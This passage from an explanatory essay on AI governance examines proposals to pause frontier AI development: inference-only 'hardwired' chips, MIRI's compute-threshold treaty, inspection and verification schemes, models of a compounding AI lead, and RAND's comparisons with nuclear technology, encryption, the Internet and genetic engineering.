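The amount of computation needed to train a dangerous model is also less stable than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which has a fairly firm minimum set by physics. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a stock of chips that is harmless now may be dangerous later. A trained model is easier to move, too. Someone who steals its weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train,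 whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium.

Bottlenecks can also prove weaker than expected. Uranium turned out to be less scarce than General Groves had assumed, and China is already trying to build its own chip supply chain.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed using chips to separate peaceful from dangerous uses. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years but let people keep using existing ones.

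Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training requires tens of thousands of chips to work as one system because they have to share their results after every step. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

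The start-up Taalas has already built an extreme version, a chip with the weights of one small Meta model permanently etched into it. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas says the chip is many times faster than Nvidia's H200, but nobody independent has published a test. Such chips are a poor investment while better models keep appearing, because their owners cannot update them, but a pause would remove that problem.

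The case that a pause in AI development is feasible rests on the chip supply chain. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, note that each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new training chips. Fithian, a statistician, says China has come closest to making everything itself but still needs parts from abroad.

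Cheating would also be hard to hide because of its scale. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. A country that wanted to train a model well beyond it would need even more chips, and would have to persuade inspectors for months or years that it was using them for something else.

#### Existing chips and better methods

Inspectors would have to find most of the training chips that already exist and check their use until new ones replaced them. Fithian thinks this is manageable because businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities. That may work for ordinary companies, but a secret government project would have no tax reason to declare its chips, and American prosecutors have alleged large-scale chip smuggling to China. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already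 sold.

More efficient training is a greater threat to a ten-year pause. Suppose a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips today and the threefold yearly improvement continues. The same model would take about 3,700 chips after three years, 410 after five and two after ten. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need training runs to test new methods, but it would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last a decade. The plan acknowledges that the possible length of a pause depends on training efficiency.

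Inference-only chips might not stop that research either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that an existing model may be able to do forbidden research just by running. Someone could use it to find better training methods, then try them on a small number of hidden chips.

The hardwired pause has an advantage over a simple promise not to train. In Gan's main example, two countries can sustain a pause for only about 19 months, because growing computing power leaves them less and less time to respond to cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan invented the payoffs and costs, but the mechanism is plausible. Ending the production of training chips would remove much of the growth in computing power and leave fewer unused chips to cause an overhang after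 the pause.

#### Consent and monopoly

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. Fithian says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. He also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If so, China would find it harder to cheat, but it might also see the plan as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

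Mint warns that developers of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists". If the new chips ran only approved models, AI would have something like the FDA's approval requirement, and the approved developers could have ten years without new competitors. Regulators would then have to control prices or open the market in some other way.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants no one to create superintelligence until it is safe, published a more restrictive plan. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both training and research, possibly for decades.

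The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model on that scale.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore slow the secret training of a prohibited model but do little to ensure that people report smaller runs.

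MIRI's plan also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, partly because training efficiency improves steadily and can also jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

They accept that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence. They think that if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If America and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

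#### How inspectors could check

Both plans depend on verification, or checking whether the other side is keeping the agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what one party might confirm to another, including the details of a training run, the safety tests a model has passed and the amount of computing power in use.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be ready in about a year. These methods would check where exported chips are, who is using them, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. The checks could support a later treaty, but they work only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost all of them to be confident that nobody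 was doing forbidden research.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors visit frontier AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. The inspectors could check whether the companies follow detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But each side would see the other's most valuable secrets, and the United States rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001 partly out of the same concern.

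### Could a lead in AI grow by itself?

An AI model can help its developer build the next model, which a bomb or a drug cannot do. If the leader's models speed up its research more than the followers' models speed up theirs, its lead could compound, which did not happen in any of the historical cases.

The forum post *AI breakout time* argues that delaying a pause is risky. The closer models already are to a dangerous level, the faster they can help someone reach it, so a late pause leaves less time to catch cheats.

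In Gan's model, AI research becomes ten times as fast between an AI that can automate programming for machine learning and one that outperforms the best human scientists. A leader at full speed covers the first half of the distance between these two points in about 15 months and the second half in three months.

Suppose a follower moves along the same path as the leader, exactly six months behind. By Gan's formula, the follower trails in capability by about 0.1 six months after the leader starts, and by about 0.7 when the leader finishes. The capability gap has grown sevenfold, though the lag is still six months. The lag itself would widen only if the leader gained more from its models than the follower gains on reaching the same level.

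This may not happen. The tenfold increase is only an assumption. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of progress. Followers can often buy access to the leader's model and use it in their own research. A wider gap also gives them more to copy.

The record so far doesn't show a leader pulling further and further ahead. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the American lead over China is close to its average since 2023. Among American companies, first place on a major index changed within weeks in September 2026. This is weak evidence about the future, because AI did little of the AI research for most of the time since 2023.

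Compounding could also help a leader recover after a pause. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly continues through a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after it restarts. This is because the follower has lost its source of ideas, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's. A rival with equally good research would be much harder to catch. Equal computing power alone would let a follower catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

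### RAND's four comparisons

The RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the Internet and encryption. Vermeer chose them because influential people already want to govern AI in similar ways.

Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software to protect its ability to spy. Determined foreign users got it anyway, while American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some products included deliberately weak encryption to satisfy the rules, and researchers were still finding resulting security flaws in 2023. He concludes that governments should be wary of policies that depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

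American agencies paid for the early research behind the Internet, then let engineers set technical standards through open discussion. This lighter approach encouraged innovation, but few people at first saw serious risks to safety or national security, so governments had less reason to control the technology.

Vermeer matches these histories to three possible futures:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls may be a useful model.
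- If it poses little danger, private organisations could govern it much as they govern the Internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should avoid repeating the mistakes they made with encryption. Shared rules among researchers, as in genetic engineering, may work better.

A single model could fit two of these futures. A frontier model needs a huge data centre to train, but once its weights are public, it becomes cheap software that anyone can copy. Controls on chips may therefore work only until the weights are released.

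Vermeer's account of genetic engineering fits AI less well than he suggests. He says the private sector led research in both fields, but that describes later biotechnology better than the period of the 1974 moratorium, when university scientists led the field.

He also predicted that a moratorium on AI would probably fail without agreement about the risks, but that a frightening incident might change this. The Hugging Face attack partly tested that prediction. It led OpenAI to pause some of its work, but the American government still rejected a wider slowdown.

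### Do the differences favour pessimists or optimists?

Pessimists think AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, which were themselves hard to restrain. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* credits American protection of allies, more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with limiting the spread of the bomb, and predicts that a similar treaty on AI would achieve little. AI also develops faster than nuclear weapons did and attracts far more private money. Copying the bomb in four years was quick in the 1940s, but a four-year lead in AI would be enormous.

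Optimists reply that monitoring chips is a fairly ordinary regulatory problem. Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed rules to American controls on Xanax, an anxiety drug. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet most people barely notice. There are fewer AI chip factories than Xanax factories. Consumer devices are a poor substitute for AI chips, since training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. There are also few leading developers, which makes an agreement easier to reach.

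The optimists are probably right that governments could monitor large-scale training today, because its supply chain can be inspected. But governments probably won't agree to do it, as the pessimists argue, since neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown.

Delay strengthens the pessimists' case, because chips keep spreading and training keeps getting cheaper. *The Closing Window* also warns that new ways of making chips could end the reliance on a few huge factories, and that releasing autonomous AI models would be almost impossible to reverse. But political opinion can also change quickly. Holliday thinks governments might consider much stronger measures within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.
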